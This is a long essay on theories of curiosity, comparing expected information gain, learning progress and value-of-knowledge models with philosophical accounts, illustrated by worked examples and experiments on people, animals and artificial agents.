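Suppose strength runs from 0 to 1, and people are asked which planet is the hottest. Someone with no clue might think of all eight planets with a strength of 0.1 each. The entropy is 3 bits, so they would score 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Someone hesitating between Venus and Mercury, with a strength of 0.8 each, has an entropy of only 1 bit but would score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Someone who knows the answer has no competing responses and would score 0. Multiplying by strength explains why people with no clue are often not very curious, which entropy alone doesn't explain.

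Another cue is the chance of success. The psychologist John Atkinson proposed that achievement motivation is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the person's estimated chance of succeeding. This product peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when P is 0.1 or 0.9. Somebody deciding whether to take up the piano could estimate P before starting to play.

Both cues are poor guides when the outcome is random. A person guessing the tosses of a fair coin always has two strong candidates and an even chance of success, so both formulas stay at their highest throughout. Ten and colleagues make the same point about any rule that favours intermediate competence. To discover that the task is hopeless, the person needs either a model that allows for randomness or a record of having failed to improve. Curiosity may therefore start because of a person's expectations and stop because of their measured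 progress.

That division would fit the hedge experiment in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, where actual progress predicted when students left a character and expected progress helped to predict their next choice. But it is a considerable concession, because on this view people can become curious without having made any progress.

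Expected information gain avoids the problem because it values an observation before anyone has made it, but the person still needs some hypotheses.

### Answers that take longer

If curiosity depends on how fast a person is learning, it should fall when the same answer takes longer to get. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* tested this in three experiments with 419 people in total.

In the first, 82 students read 40 trivia questions. To see the answer, they had to press a key 15 times for half of the questions, which took 3.4 seconds on average, and 60 times for the rest, which took 11.5 seconds. They knew how many presses a question required when they rated their curiosity from 1 to 7. If each answer provides the same amount of information, the slow answers provide it at less than a third of the speed. Yet the average rating was 3.53 for the quick answers and 3.56 for the slow ones.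 A statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect by a factor of about 133.

The second experiment revealed each answer one letter at a time, and people rated their curiosity after working for the first letter. Half of them could then skip the remaining letters. These people chose to continue on 49% of the quick questions and 41% of the slow ones, so they had noticed the difference and acted on it. They also continued far more often when they were more curious, on 5% of the questions they had rated 1 and 83% of those they had rated 7. Among the people who had no choice, curiosity ratings were slightly higher for the quick answers, but this difference disappeared after excluding questions whose answers they felt certain they knew.

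The third experiment made failure possible. To see an answer, 163 students had to find a hidden word in a grid of letters within nine seconds. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they attempted and 42% of the hard ones. Students who had to attempt every puzzle gave an average rating of 4.18 before easy puzzles and 4.17 before hard ones. Students who could choose attempted about 90% of the easy puzzles and 80% of the hard ones.

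This result is also a problem for expected information gain if the formula is applied to the whole action. Suppose an answer provides 1 bit of information. An attempt at an easy puzzle then yields 0.95 bits on average and an attempt at a hard one only 0.42 bits, yet people were equally curious about both. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* tentatively suggests that curiosity responds to an idealised version of learning, meaning what a person would learn if they got the answer. On that reading, curiosity depends on the information in the answer. The chance of getting it and the work involved matter only when the person decides whether to pursue it.

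One good reply on behalf of learning progress is that most versions of the theory don't measure the speed of learning in seconds. The robot measured the change in its errors over a number of experiences, and pressing a key 60 times doesn't change how many facts a person learns per answer. The experiments therefore count only against a version in which curiosity follows learning per unit of time.

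The other reply is that pressing keys has nothing to do with learning the answer. An organic chemistry course takes effort because the material is hard, so the effort is a sign that progress will be slow. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* allows that this kind of effort might well reduce curiosity. It also points out that people may not judge their own curiosity accurately. If their choices are the better measure, curiosity may be sensitive to effort after all, but people might also have skipped questions simply to finish sooner.

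### Useless knowledge

A learner can make rapid progress on something that will never matter to it. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, object that an agent which seeks only progress will not give priority to what is useful. They start instead from the problem that curiosity might exist to solve. An agent will meet some of the things around it again, and will earn a reward each time it responds correctly. It doesn't have time to learn about everything, so it has to choose. They define the value of its knowledge as

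V = Σ pᵢ cᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of meeting thing i in future and cᵢ is the agent's confidence that it would respond correctly. A little more time spent on thing i raises V by pᵢ multiplied by the rate at which cᵢ is growing. A rational agent should be most curious about whatever makes this product largest.

What a curious agent should explore depends on how its confidence grows and on what it is likely to meet. Suppose confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off, following c = 1 − e^(−αt), where t is the time already spent and α is the speed of learning. Confidence grows at a rate of α(1 − c), which is highest when the agent knows nothing. If the agent is equally likely to meet everything again, it should choose whatever it knows least about, so it will appear to seek novelty.

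Now suppose that the things it has met most often are also the ones it is most likely to meet again. A doctor who has worked in a town for a year and never seen a certain disease has reason to think it rare there, so studying it would probably be a waste of time. She already knows how to treat the commonest diseases. The most useful ones to study are those she sees fairly often but is still unsure about. In this case pᵢ is proportional to t, and since t = −ln(1 − c)/α, the gain in value is proportional to

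−(1 − c) ln(1 − c)

This is zero both for a complete mystery and for something the agent has mastered, and it peaks at a confidence of about 0.63.

| Current confidence | Relative gain if everything is equally likely to recur | Relative gain if familiar things are likelier to recur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
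| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Dubey and Griffiths conclude that their theory includes, as special cases, both the theories that link curiosity to novelty and those that link it to moderate uncertainty, and they report that their experiments confirmed its predictions. Learning progress favours things of middling difficulty only if learning starts slowly, then speeds up and finally levels off, though it is commonly assumed to favour them in general. Ten and colleagues show this with an S-shaped curve from earlier work by Son and Sethi, in which competence b grows at a rate proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest when b is one half. With the learning curve used in the table, the middle column gives the growth of confidence whatever the agent is likely to meet, so a progress-seeking doctor would study the disease she has never seen.

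Ten and colleagues argue that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. If progress means the gain in an agent's overall competence, a theorist can weight each task by its importance or by the chance that it will come up. Dubey and Griffiths' recommended quantity is then a weighted form of learning progress. Equal weights lead the agent to acquire the broadest range of skills, while unequal weights lead it to acquire the most useful ones. This is a good answer to the objection that learning progress must ignore usefulness, but the weights come from outside the learner's record of improvement, and the robot that followed its errors had no such weights.

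Chartouny and colleagues defend progress differently. They point out that machine learning agents often use it to choose among goals, moving on to harder ones as they master the easier ones, and they cite a review by Molinaro and Collins that gives progress a prominent role in the goals people pursue. This shows that progress can help a learner decide which goal to practise, but not that it leads the learner to goals worth achieving, since an agent could work through a series of ever harder and equally pointless puzzles.

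Information gain has the same problem with usefulness. One bit about which toy is in the blue box counts the same as one bit about whether a mushroom is poisonous. EPIG offers a similar remedy by counting only information about the cases a learner expects to face. The distribution of those cases plays the same role as pᵢ.

However, people do not always seem to be curious about what is useful. Gershman and Niv let people choose between a familiar option that paid out half the time and a new one that past experience in that setting suggested would pay out only 20% of the time. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* reports that participants chose the new option on more than 40% of trials. At those odds, each such choice gave up an average of 0.3 payouts. Dubey and Griffiths could answer that they describe what curiosity is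 for, and that a tendency which usually leads to useful knowledge may fail to do so in an unusual task. They explicitly do not claim that human curiosity is rational.

That answer makes their theory harder to refute. The theory can already accommodate a preference for novelty or for moderate uncertainty, depending on its assumptions about the environment, and Ten and colleagues complain that such theorists seldom make testable claims about whether their assumptions hold. The theory makes a definite prediction only when an experimenter controls which things will recur, or measures what people expect to recur. Gruaz and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their simulated mazes, where the best reward depended on both the environment and the objective. They suggest that experiments may give conflicting results about what people seek because different tasks call for different strategies.

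The formula for V also seems to discourage curiosity about new topics. Suppose an agent knows of two topics, expects each to come up half the time, and has a confidence of 0.9 in both, so V is 0.9. If it then discovers a third topic, about which it knows nothing, and now expects each to come up a third of the time, V drops to 0.6. An agent whose only goal was to keep V high would therefore avoid discovering new topics. Ten and colleagues raise this problem for every theory in their review that starts from an ideal learner, including the one based on learning progress, because these theories all assume a fixed list of things to learn.

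One could reply that the discovery doesn't make the agent's knowledge less valuable. The third topic was always going to come up, so the value was 0.6 all along and the agent had overestimated it. But to act on this, the agent would have to suspect that its list is incomplete and assign some value to extending it. Expected information gain has the same limitation because it also needs a list of hypotheses.

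## Is curiosity a desire for information, for an answer or for knowledge?

A formula that predicted every choice curious people make would still not show what they want. The girl with the toy boxes would probably say that she wants to know what is in the blue one. The strongest of the three claims that researchers base on the formula is that being curious is nothing more than seeking information. If so, wanting to know something should be the same as wanting bits of information. Philosophers have several accounts of curiosity, and nearly all of them pose problems for this claim.

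### Wanting to know

Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, argues that curiosity is a desire whose content is a question, and that only knowing the answer satisfies it. He compares it with hunger. A pill might make a starving man feel full, but he would still lack nourishment, which is what hunger is a desire for. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced of a false answer may stop asking, but her curiosity only seems satisfied. Whitcomb is replying to the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who held that conviction is enough.

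Whitcomb's main evidence concerns when it is right to stop inquiring. It sounds wrong to say "I know that it's raining, but I'm curious: is it?" Someone with one ticket in an enormous lottery is justified in believing that it will lose, and her belief is almost certainly true. Yet Whitcomb thinks she should not treat the question as closed before the draw, because she does not know. If there are a million tickets, her uncertainty is only about 0.00002 bits, so by the formula she has almost nothing left to find out.

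This is a good argument that the proper end of an inquiry is knowledge rather than low entropy, but a weaker one about how curious people are. The ticket holder has money at stake, and few people would wonder whether a stranger's ticket had lost. The strength of curiosity may depend on uncertainty even if only knowledge satisfies it.

Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends the simpler view that curiosity is just a desire to know, but refines it to handle three difficult cases. Someone who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. People can want to keep knowledge they already have. And a person may be very curious about what is in a box but refuse to look because knowing would kill her. Haziza therefore defines curiosity as an intrinsic desire to come to know something, which other desires can outweigh. This is close to the experimenters'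 definition, a desire for non-instrumental information, but with knowledge in place of information.

Haziza's new evidence comes from the phrase "curious to". If Ann is curious to see Bob's painting and then sees it, she may want to see it again for pleasure, but she won't be curious to see it again unless there is something more she wants to find out. People can want to guess who won a game or to be sure of an answer, but it is odd to say they are curious to guess or curious to be sure. The last example counts against the identity claim, since being sure of an answer is roughly the same as having zero entropy. Haziza finds the same construction in French and Hebrew, but this is all evidence about how people talk, and they could still be misdescribing their state of mind.

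### Animals and questions

The main objection to defining curiosity as a desire to know is that this makes it a desire about one's own state of mind, and a cat that sniffs at a new object may have no concept of knowledge. Friedman, in *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013), and Peter Carruthers, in work from 2018, concluded that curiosity is an attitude towards a question and involves no thought about knowing. Its content is a question, such as why dogs wag their tails, while the content of a belief is a proposition, such as that they do. On this view, a lost bee looks for its hive because it is in a state whose content is "where the hive is", which requires it to represent places and hives but not its own ignorance.

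Grammar gives some support to this view, because people can be curious why dogs wag their tails but not "curious that" they do. Friedman warns against relying on this, since the words for such attitudes behave inconsistently. Whitcomb calls curiosity a desire but also accepts that its content is a question, partly because small children seem able to be curious without any concept of what would satisfy their curiosity. Haziza objects that a question alone is too little to be the content of a desire. Wanting to know what Bob is doing and wanting to see what Bob is doing are different desires, but they would have the same content if that content were only the question.

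Haziza has two answers to the argument from animals. First, the evidence that an animal is curious is behaviour such as sniffing and approaching, which is equally good evidence that the animal wants to know. People also say that a cat wants to look out of the window, which is already a desire about the cat's own perception. Second, all sides agree that curious animals can detect their own ignorance and act until it ends, and Haziza sees no reason to require more for a desire to know. An agent can desire a condition without having a concept of it, if the agent can tell whether the condition holds and reliably brings it about when it does not.

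The first answer is fair, but the second may imply that too many things have desires. A thermostat registers whether a room is warm and turns on the heating when it is not, but hardly anyone thinks it wants warmth. Haziza could restrict the principle to creatures that already have desires, but would then have to explain which creatures those are.

### An urge to investigate

Carruthers later moved away from his first position. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), he still held that creatures with no conception of minds can be curious, but accepted that the desire-to-know view is partly right. He suggested that the brain has a signal for ignorance, which competes with the signals for familiar things. His third account, in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, retains the ignorance signal but no longer includes the question.

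On the motoric theory, when an animal meets something it can't identify, the signal for ignorance prevails over competing signals and triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. The animal finds those actions attractive. What it learns is rewarding and weakens the signal, so the urges fade. Gaining knowledge is still the function of curiosity, as taking in nutrients is the function of hunger, but the animal does not have to represent knowledge as its goal.

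One reason to doubt that curiosity is a desire for an answer is that it fades gradually. A rat pup in a new maze loses interest bit by bit as it learns the layout. But someone who asks what is near here has an answer once he hears that there is a church a block away, and if the pup wanted only that kind of answer, it should stop exploring after the first corner. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* considers the reply that the pup's question is about all the landmarks it needs, but finds such a question too sophisticated for a rat or a bee. A better reply may be that a question can be partly answered, and entropy can measure how much. If a maze has eight junctions, each equally likely to be open or blocked, the layout has 8 bits of uncertainty. Visiting one junction removes 1 bit, which answers one-eighth of the question of what the layout is.

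The other reason is that animals weigh curiosity against other motives. Someone who meets a bear may be both curious about what it will do and afraid of it. Fear makes running away attractive, but it is hard to see how the question "what will the bear do?" could be attractive or unattractive on its own, or how anyone could weigh it against the fear if it isn't. In the motoric theory, the person compares two actions, staying to watch and running away.

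It is harder for the theory to explain why a person wonders how the universe began. Carruthers proposes that rewards for learning gradually attach to new topics and new actions. A child hears "What will little bear do?", sees the page turn, and discovers that such questions lead to learning, so she starts asking them. Carruthers concedes that curiosity is harder to explain when nothing in view prompts it. If the theory is right, it counts against the identity claim as much as against the view that curiosity is a desire to know, because a curious animal would gain information without wanting it as such or calculating how much to expect.

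### Curiosity that no answer ends

All these accounts assume that curiosity has a natural end. In *Two Kinds of Curiosity* (2023), Daniela Dover describes a form that does not fit them, which she calls erotic curiosity and models on erotic love in Plato's *Symposium*. It concerns an object instead of a question, and the object matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually. In *Love's Curiosity* she describes it as a desire to go on inquiring indefinitely, in contrast to a desire for stable knowledge. People change in response to how others interpret them, so a lover who insists on having someone figured out may confine them to that interpretation.

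Whitcomb and Haziza would both say that to be curious about an object, such as a person, is to have questions about it or to want to know something about it. A lover's curiosity would then be a long series of ordinary curiosities. This explains why it lasts, but not why the lover would be sorry if it ended, because someone who wants only the answers should be glad to receive them all at once.

The formula has the same difficulty. An agent that maximises its total information gain may prefer an inexhaustible source, but it values each question only for the bits it will yield. The agent would also need a fixed set of possibilities about the loved person, whereas part of Dover's point is that the inquiry changes the person. It is debatable whether this attitude is a kind of curiosity or a part of love that includes curiosity. If it is curiosity, no single account in terms of answers covers every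 case.

### Surprise as the reward, knowledge as the aim

In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) defends the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and tries to make it fit animals. She argues that surprise is the reward that drives a curious animal, while curiosity aims at gaining knowledge. An animal can feel surprise without having a concept of knowledge.

Evidence that animals want more than food and safety goes back more than a century. When rats that had gone without food for 24 hours returned to cages with fresh bedding, they explored the bedding before they ate. Octopuses handled food more when hungry, but handled plastic toys equally often whether hungry or not. In Hsee and Ruan's experiment, people knew that pens with red stickers would give a shock, green ones would not, and yellow ones might. In four minutes they clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and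 1.03 red ones.

Animals learn by predicting what will happen and correcting the prediction when it fails, so an event that violates an expectation is usually a chance to learn. Animals and machines can learn this way without curiosity, while pursuing food or points, but they then have to wait for their predictions to fail. An animal that finds surprise rewarding will repeat the kinds of action that have led to surprise before. Learning removes sources of surprise while curiosity leads the animal to new ones, and Nagel thinks this opposition makes knowledge grow faster. Learning faster matters because food is scarce and often takes a long series of actions to reach. She cites an experiment in which a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden exit. Only rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore escaped within three minutes.

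Carruthers suggested that curiosity nearly always begins with a failed prediction. But Nagel points out that a sealed envelope on the hall table can make someone more curious every day, even though it looks as expected. In her account, the surprise can come at the end, as the reward for opening the envelope.

Even if surprise is the reward, Nagel argues, the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge, and surprise is a marker that usually accompanies that gain. Nagel compares curiosity to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain detect changes in the concentration of ions, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance, and in some diseases the ion concentration does not reflect that balance. Similarly, an illusion can be surprising but leave the animal with a false belief, in which case curiosity has failed to serve its function.

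Nagel also has to show that the aim is knowledge and not just belief. Carruthers sometimes wrote that any belief that answers the question is enough, and Nagel objects that false answers are answers too. If curiosity only ended an animal's indecision, it would make the animal bolder without making it right, and boldness is not always an advantage. Knowledge is different because, as Nagel said in a lecture, *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), nobody can know something false. She uses reinforcement learning to show how a state of mind could depend on the truth in this way. An agent with a false belief may earn rewards by luck for a while, but further trials tend to expose the error, whereas an accurate belief lasts because acting on it keeps working.

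Nagel makes a strong case that the function of curiosity is to produce knowledge. But Carruthers accepts that too, and *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* calls it the "anodyne" sense in which curiosity aims at knowledge. To conclude that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, Nagel must also assume that a motive's function determines what it is a desire for. Her comparison with thirst makes that assumption natural but doesn't prove it.

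Nagel says fairly little about learning progress. She lists two ways to build a reward for surprise, from prediction error or from improvement in prediction, and notes that some systems combine them. In a footnote she says improvement is hard to reward because a robot can seem to improve just by turning to a blank wall, and she cites Pathak and colleagues' 2017 remark that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. That remark is too pessimistic for small problems, since Oudeyer and colleagues' robot had already sorted its experiences into regions to measure it, though this is much harder in a world as varied as an animal's.

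Appealing to surprise also raises problems. Nagel thinks white noise is unsurprising because nobody has a particular expectation about the next image, so by "surprise" she means the violation of a definite expectation, not just low probability. Yet she counts coin tosses as mildly surprising, and admits that artificial agents can get stuck producing such events. She asks why people who click the yellow pens don't also spend their days tossing coins. She suggests that a click reveals something lasting about the pen. This creates new expectations that later events may violate, so a learner seeking surprise in the long run will prefer pens to coins.

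That would work only if the later surprises outweighed an endless supply of small surprises from the coin. Expected information gain explains the preference more directly. If the unknown is how the pen or the coin works, the first click of the pen may yield a whole bit, while a toss of a coin known to be fair yields none. Wanting knowledge doesn't by itself distinguish the two cases, because someone who sees a coin land heads now knows that it landed heads.

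### Bits that lead away from the truth

The formula doesn't capture Nagel's contrast between information and knowledge, because a learner calculates expected information gain from its own model. Suppose the blue box holds the toy car, and the girl's parents have taped it shut until after dinner. She still thinks the car and the rabbit are equally likely. Her brother has looked inside, and she believes he tells the truth nine times in ten, so asking him has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits, the same as tossing coin A. He teases her by saying it's the rabbit. Her cousin then repeats what he said, and the girl takes the cousin for an independent, equally reliable witness.

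| | Before asking | After her brother's answer | After her cousin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability she gives the car, which is the truth | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Her uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.095 bits |
| Reduction in uncertainty so far | 0 | 0.531 bits | 0.905 bits |
| Movement towards the truth so far | 0 | −2.32 bits | −5.36 bits |

The last row is log₂ of the probability she now gives the car divided by the probability she gave it at first. By the usual measures she has gained nine-tenths of a bit, but she is much further from knowing what is in the box. She also has less reason to check, because she now expects only 0.095 bits from opening the box, down from 1 bit at the start.

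A defender of the formula can reply that it does favour questions that bring the girl closer to the truth, as far as she can judge. Before she asks her brother, she expects his answer to move her 0.85 bits towards the truth nine times in ten and 2.32 bits away from it once in ten. The average is 0.531 bits, which equals the expected information gain, as the formula for mutual information implies. A girl who simply wanted to know would also have asked her brother, because she too could judge the question only by her own beliefs.

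The reply is right about how she should choose, but it doesn't explain what would satisfy her. If she learned after dinner that her brother had lied, she would not say that she had got what she wanted when she asked him. On Whitcomb's and Nagel's views, even moving towards the truth would not be enough to satisfy her. Suppose her brother had guessed correctly, without looking, that the car was in the box. She would have moved 0.85 bits towards the truth, but only by luck, so she would not know what was in the box.

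Nagel can add that the world tends to correct such mistakes. When the girl opens the box, the car will surprise her by more than 6 bits, and she may trust her relatives less. But if her parents gave the box away unopened, she would stay confident in her mistaken belief.

### Matching the unknown to the question

The second gap is that the formula treats all bits as equal. The girl could gain 3 bits by turning over a card that is equally likely to show any of eight pictures, three times as many as the blue box offers, and still be curious about the box. The usual remedy is to define the unknown, h, as what she wonders about. If h is the toy in the box, turning over the card gives her 0 bits.

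Friedman uses a standard account of questions that suits this remedy well. The possible complete answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every case, as the outcomes in a probability distribution must. In her example, one person is curious about who ate the last slice of pizza and another about whether Alice ate it. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects. The first person then has 2 bits of uncertainty and the second has 0.811 bits. If both learn that Alice did not eat it, the second person's uncertainty falls to zero, while the first still has 1.585 bits. These results match Friedman's view that the news completely satisfies the second person's curiosity but only partly satisfies the first's.

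Other questions fit the formula less well. Haziza discusses someone who is curious about where she can buy an Italian newspaper and needs only one or two places, not a full list. Suppose there are four shops, and each independently has an even chance of selling one. If h is the full list of shops that do, she has 4 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the first shop sells the paper removes 1 bit either way, but a yes satisfies her and a no leaves her as curious as before. She also can't replace the list with a probability distribution over satisfactory answers, because several shops may sell the paper, so the answers don't exclude one another. A designer could reward her for being able to name a shop, but that would measure the value of the information instead of counting bits.

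For questions with exclusive answers that a person can list, then, choosing the unknown closes the gap, but it changes the identity claim. Being curious would consist in seeking information about a particular question, which the formula takes as given, rather than seeking information as such. This is close to what Friedman and Whitcomb already say, but it adds a way to measure progress. The first gap also remains, because the girl had the right unknown when her brother misled her.

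Choosing an unknown for each question also doesn't explain why a person would care more about whether a mushroom is poisonous than about which toy is in a box.

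## Is a machine that maximises information gain curious?

A hungry person who finds a wild mushroom has a good reason to find out whether it is poisonous, even if mushrooms bore her. A machine could likewise seek information only as a means to something else, or information could be its only reward, as it is for the agent that Sun and colleagues designed. Whether such machines have what people call curiosity is a separate question from whether a capable machine needs it, since a machine might be curious without benefiting from it, or learn everything it needs without being curious.

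### Five properties of curiosity

Anyone who defines curiosity as a desire to know has to decide whether a machine can have desires. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, set definitions aside and describe how curious learners behave. From research on people and other animals, they draw five properties of specific curiosity:

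- **Directedness.** A curious learner acts to find out a particular thing that it knows it doesn't know. In one experiment, researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and told people that the answer was in the stairwell. More people then used the stairs.
- **Cessation when satisfied.** The learner stops looking once it has the answer. A rat will keep pressing a lever that delivers food, but a reader who knows who the murderer is has no curiosity left about that page.
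- **Voluntary exposure.** People seek out things that will make them curious, such as puzzles and mystery novels.
- **Transience.** Curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention. People who had failed to solve a puzzle were less willing to work for the solution a day later than immediately afterwards.
- **Coherent long-term learning.** Curiosity favours questions connected with what the learner already knows.

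Ady and colleagues argue that the usual intrinsic rewards don't produce this pattern. An agent receives such a reward only after observing something, so it learns to return to places that were recently new or surprising. By contrast, a reader who wants to know what happens next has to turn to a page she hasn't seen.

This criticism fits rewards for novelty and prediction error better than it fits expected information gain, which an agent can calculate before it looks.

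| Property | Does an agent that always maximises expected information gain have it? |
|---|---|
| Directedness | Partly. It can plan a route to an unknown, but it heads for whatever offers the most bits and doesn't take up one question and pursue it. |
| Cessation when satisfied | Yes, for a question with a fixed answer. Once the blue box is open, looking again is worth 0 bits. |
| Voluntary exposure | Partly. If it plans ahead it will unlock a drawer of new coins, but only for the answers inside. |
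| Transience | No. If something better interrupts it, the unfinished question keeps its full value. |
| Coherent long-term learning | Only if its hypotheses link one topic to another. Otherwise a bit about an unrelated subject counts the same. |

### An agent with a bookshop

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with the first three properties. It moves upwards or sideways around an 11-by-11 grid and returns to the bottom when it leaves the top. The centre square represents a bookshop. Whenever the agent enters it, the program picks a random square near the top as a target. This target represents the answer to a question that has just made the agent curious. The agent takes the shortest route there. When it arrives, the target disappears and the agent goes back to wandering, favouring squares it has learned to value.

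While the agent is curious, each square has a temporary negative value, which represents the discomfort of not knowing and is lower the further the square is from the target. When the agent leaves a square, the program subtracts this negative value from the square's lasting value, which raises the lasting value. The squares furthest from the target therefore gain the most, and every search starts at the bookshop, where the agent's questions arise. In 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the agent learned to return to the bookshop, while the lasting value of the target squares, where it had found the answers, stayed close to zero.

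Ady and colleagues then removed one property at a time. Without directedness, the agent settled into arbitrary loops and reached an average of 1.2 targets per run. Without cessation, it went straight to its first target and stayed there until the run ended. Without the learning rule that produces voluntary exposure, it reached an average of 54.2 targets, far fewer than the complete agent, because it came across the bookshop only by chance and never learned to go back.

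Some of these results follow directly from the design, since an agent that doesn't head for targets will rarely reach them. Voluntary exposure is more interesting because the agent had to learn it. But in a grid 101 squares wide, where the agent no longer restarted from a fixed square, it sometimes got stuck in an area it had come to value on the way to an earlier target. Ady and colleagues also supplied by hand the parts of curiosity that may be hardest, noticing that something is unknown and guessing where the answer might be.

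The agent has a perfect map and knows where the target is before it sets off, so it gains 0 bits of information by arriving. Strictly speaking, it also lacks directedness, which requires something unknown. But the experiment shows that rules unrelated to information gain can produce a cycle of meeting a question, pursuing it and stopping. A program that picks web pages for a user to label gains information without going through this cycle. If being curious means behaving as Ady and colleagues describe, maximising information gain is not enough to make a machine curious.

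### The value of information

A machine that isn't curious may still have a reason to look for information, because information can improve its decisions. The value of information is the amount by which a learner expects an observation to improve the outcome of a decision. If U(a) is the payoff the learner expects from action a, and U(a | y) is the payoff it would expect after observing y, then

VOI = Σ p(y) maxₐ U(a | y) − maxₐ U(a)

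The first term is the average payoff if the learner observes y and then chooses the best action, and the second is the payoff from choosing now.

Suppose someone offers the learner £1 for correctly naming the bias of coin A. Without a toss, it can only guess, so its expected prize is £0.50. After one toss, it can name the bias that the result favours and be right nine times in ten.

| Tosses of A before answering | None | One | Two | Three |
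|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | £0.50 | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.972 |
| Value of the latest toss | – | £0.40 | £0 | £0.072 |
| Expected information gain of the latest toss | – | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 0.120 bits |

The second toss provides 0.211 bits but has no value by itself, because neither result would lead the learner to a better answer. If the first toss was a head, a second head confirms the answer the learner was already going to give. A tail leaves even odds, so that answer is still as good as the other. Information has value in this sense only if it might change what the learner does. This is also why a hungry person should care more about the mushroom than about which toy is in a box.

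The second toss can make a third worthwhile, because the third settles the matter if the first two disagree. Suppose each toss costs a penny. A learner that looks only one toss ahead will answer after the first, while one that looks further ahead will toss again, and then a third time only if the results differ. The extra tosses cost 1.18p on average and add 7.2p to the expected prize. If the first two tosses agree, the learner should stop, because a third would be worth less than a penny even though it would still provide 0.030 bits of information.

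### Learning without wanting to know

The learner playing for the prize would never pay to toss the coin if there were no prize. It still looks curious, because it tosses the coin, tosses it again as if to check, and stops when the results agree.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a general argument of this kind in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks people confuse three things: curiosity as something enjoyable that we value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave us, and curiosity as a set of behaviours that help us understand the world. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, such as noticing what surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation, but that doesn't mean it will value discovery for its own sake. Soares compares this with survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee should avoid trucks, but it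 doesn't need a fear of death to do so, because it can work out that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked.

Soares responds to people who assume that advanced AI must be curious in the way humans are. Some of them also expect a curious AI to keep humans around because there is so much to learn about them. He replies that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity.

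One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of information that turns out to be useful in unexpected ways. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of someone who digs at an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and finds treasure. It replies that people have instincts about what to investigate because similar investigations benefited their ancestors. An AI could study such cases and adopt a policy, such as always investigating a strange squawking noise in the bathroom but looking into odd patches of ground only when that takes little time or effort. It could update this policy much faster than evolution can change instincts. Human curiosity is not well suited to modern knowledge. For example, the mathematics of lightning often bores students, even though it is far more useful than stories about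 Thor.

This is a good answer, but it makes the two kinds of agent more alike. An agent with such a policy investigates certain things without working out the benefit each time, much as an agent with a drive would. The main difference is that the agent with the policy would give it up if it stopped being useful.

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that machines will always need even curious behaviour. He argues that curiosity is worthwhile only if the environment is unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The learner must also remember what it discovers, be able to use it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. Machines can avoid some of this effort because engineers can copy what one machine has learned into others, and machines can learn from records of what people have already tried.

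Branwen adds that a large group of robots that share their experience might explore best if each one picked a hypothesis and acted on it until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, which looks like the opposite of curiosity. A single agent that had learned the best way to explore "may superficially look like" it has a drive, but it would not value information for its own sake. It would ignore some things that an observer expected it to investigate, just as the learner playing for £1 ignores the last 0.030 bits.

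### When a drive pays

Agents can rarely plan far enough ahead to find the best way to explore, and to calculate the value of information they must also know which decisions they will face. A drive to seek information can make up for short-sighted planning. In the coin game, a learner that looks only one toss ahead sees no value in the second toss and stops too soon. A learner with the drive will toss again and may reach the third toss, which is worth something, though it will also waste some pennies after two heads.

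Nagel thinks curiosity is worthwhile for animals because food is scarce, but accepts that an agent can gain knowledge without being curious. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nagel thinks it knows which move is best in many positions. But chess suits an incurious learner because the whole board is visible and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, so the program soon learns whether it played well.

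An animal sees only a small part of its surroundings and rarely gets rewards. Nagel compares its situation with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player who presses buttons at random will reach the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, plays many other video games better than people do, but it scored no points in this one after a million rounds of training. Agents with a curiosity bonus have done far better. Nagel also cites the theorist Gianluca Baldassarre, who argues that animals learn poorly when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. Curiosity rewards them at once for learning skills and facts, which they can later combine to get food.

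This is strong evidence that an agent needs some way of looking for information when rewards are rare, but weaker evidence that it needs a drive. MuZero plans its moves but doesn't estimate what it would gain by finding something out, so it lacks both the drive and Soares's alternative to it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* warns against treating delight in discovery and no interest in learning as the only two options. The comparison with MuZero doesn't test an agent that reasons well about what it doesn't know.

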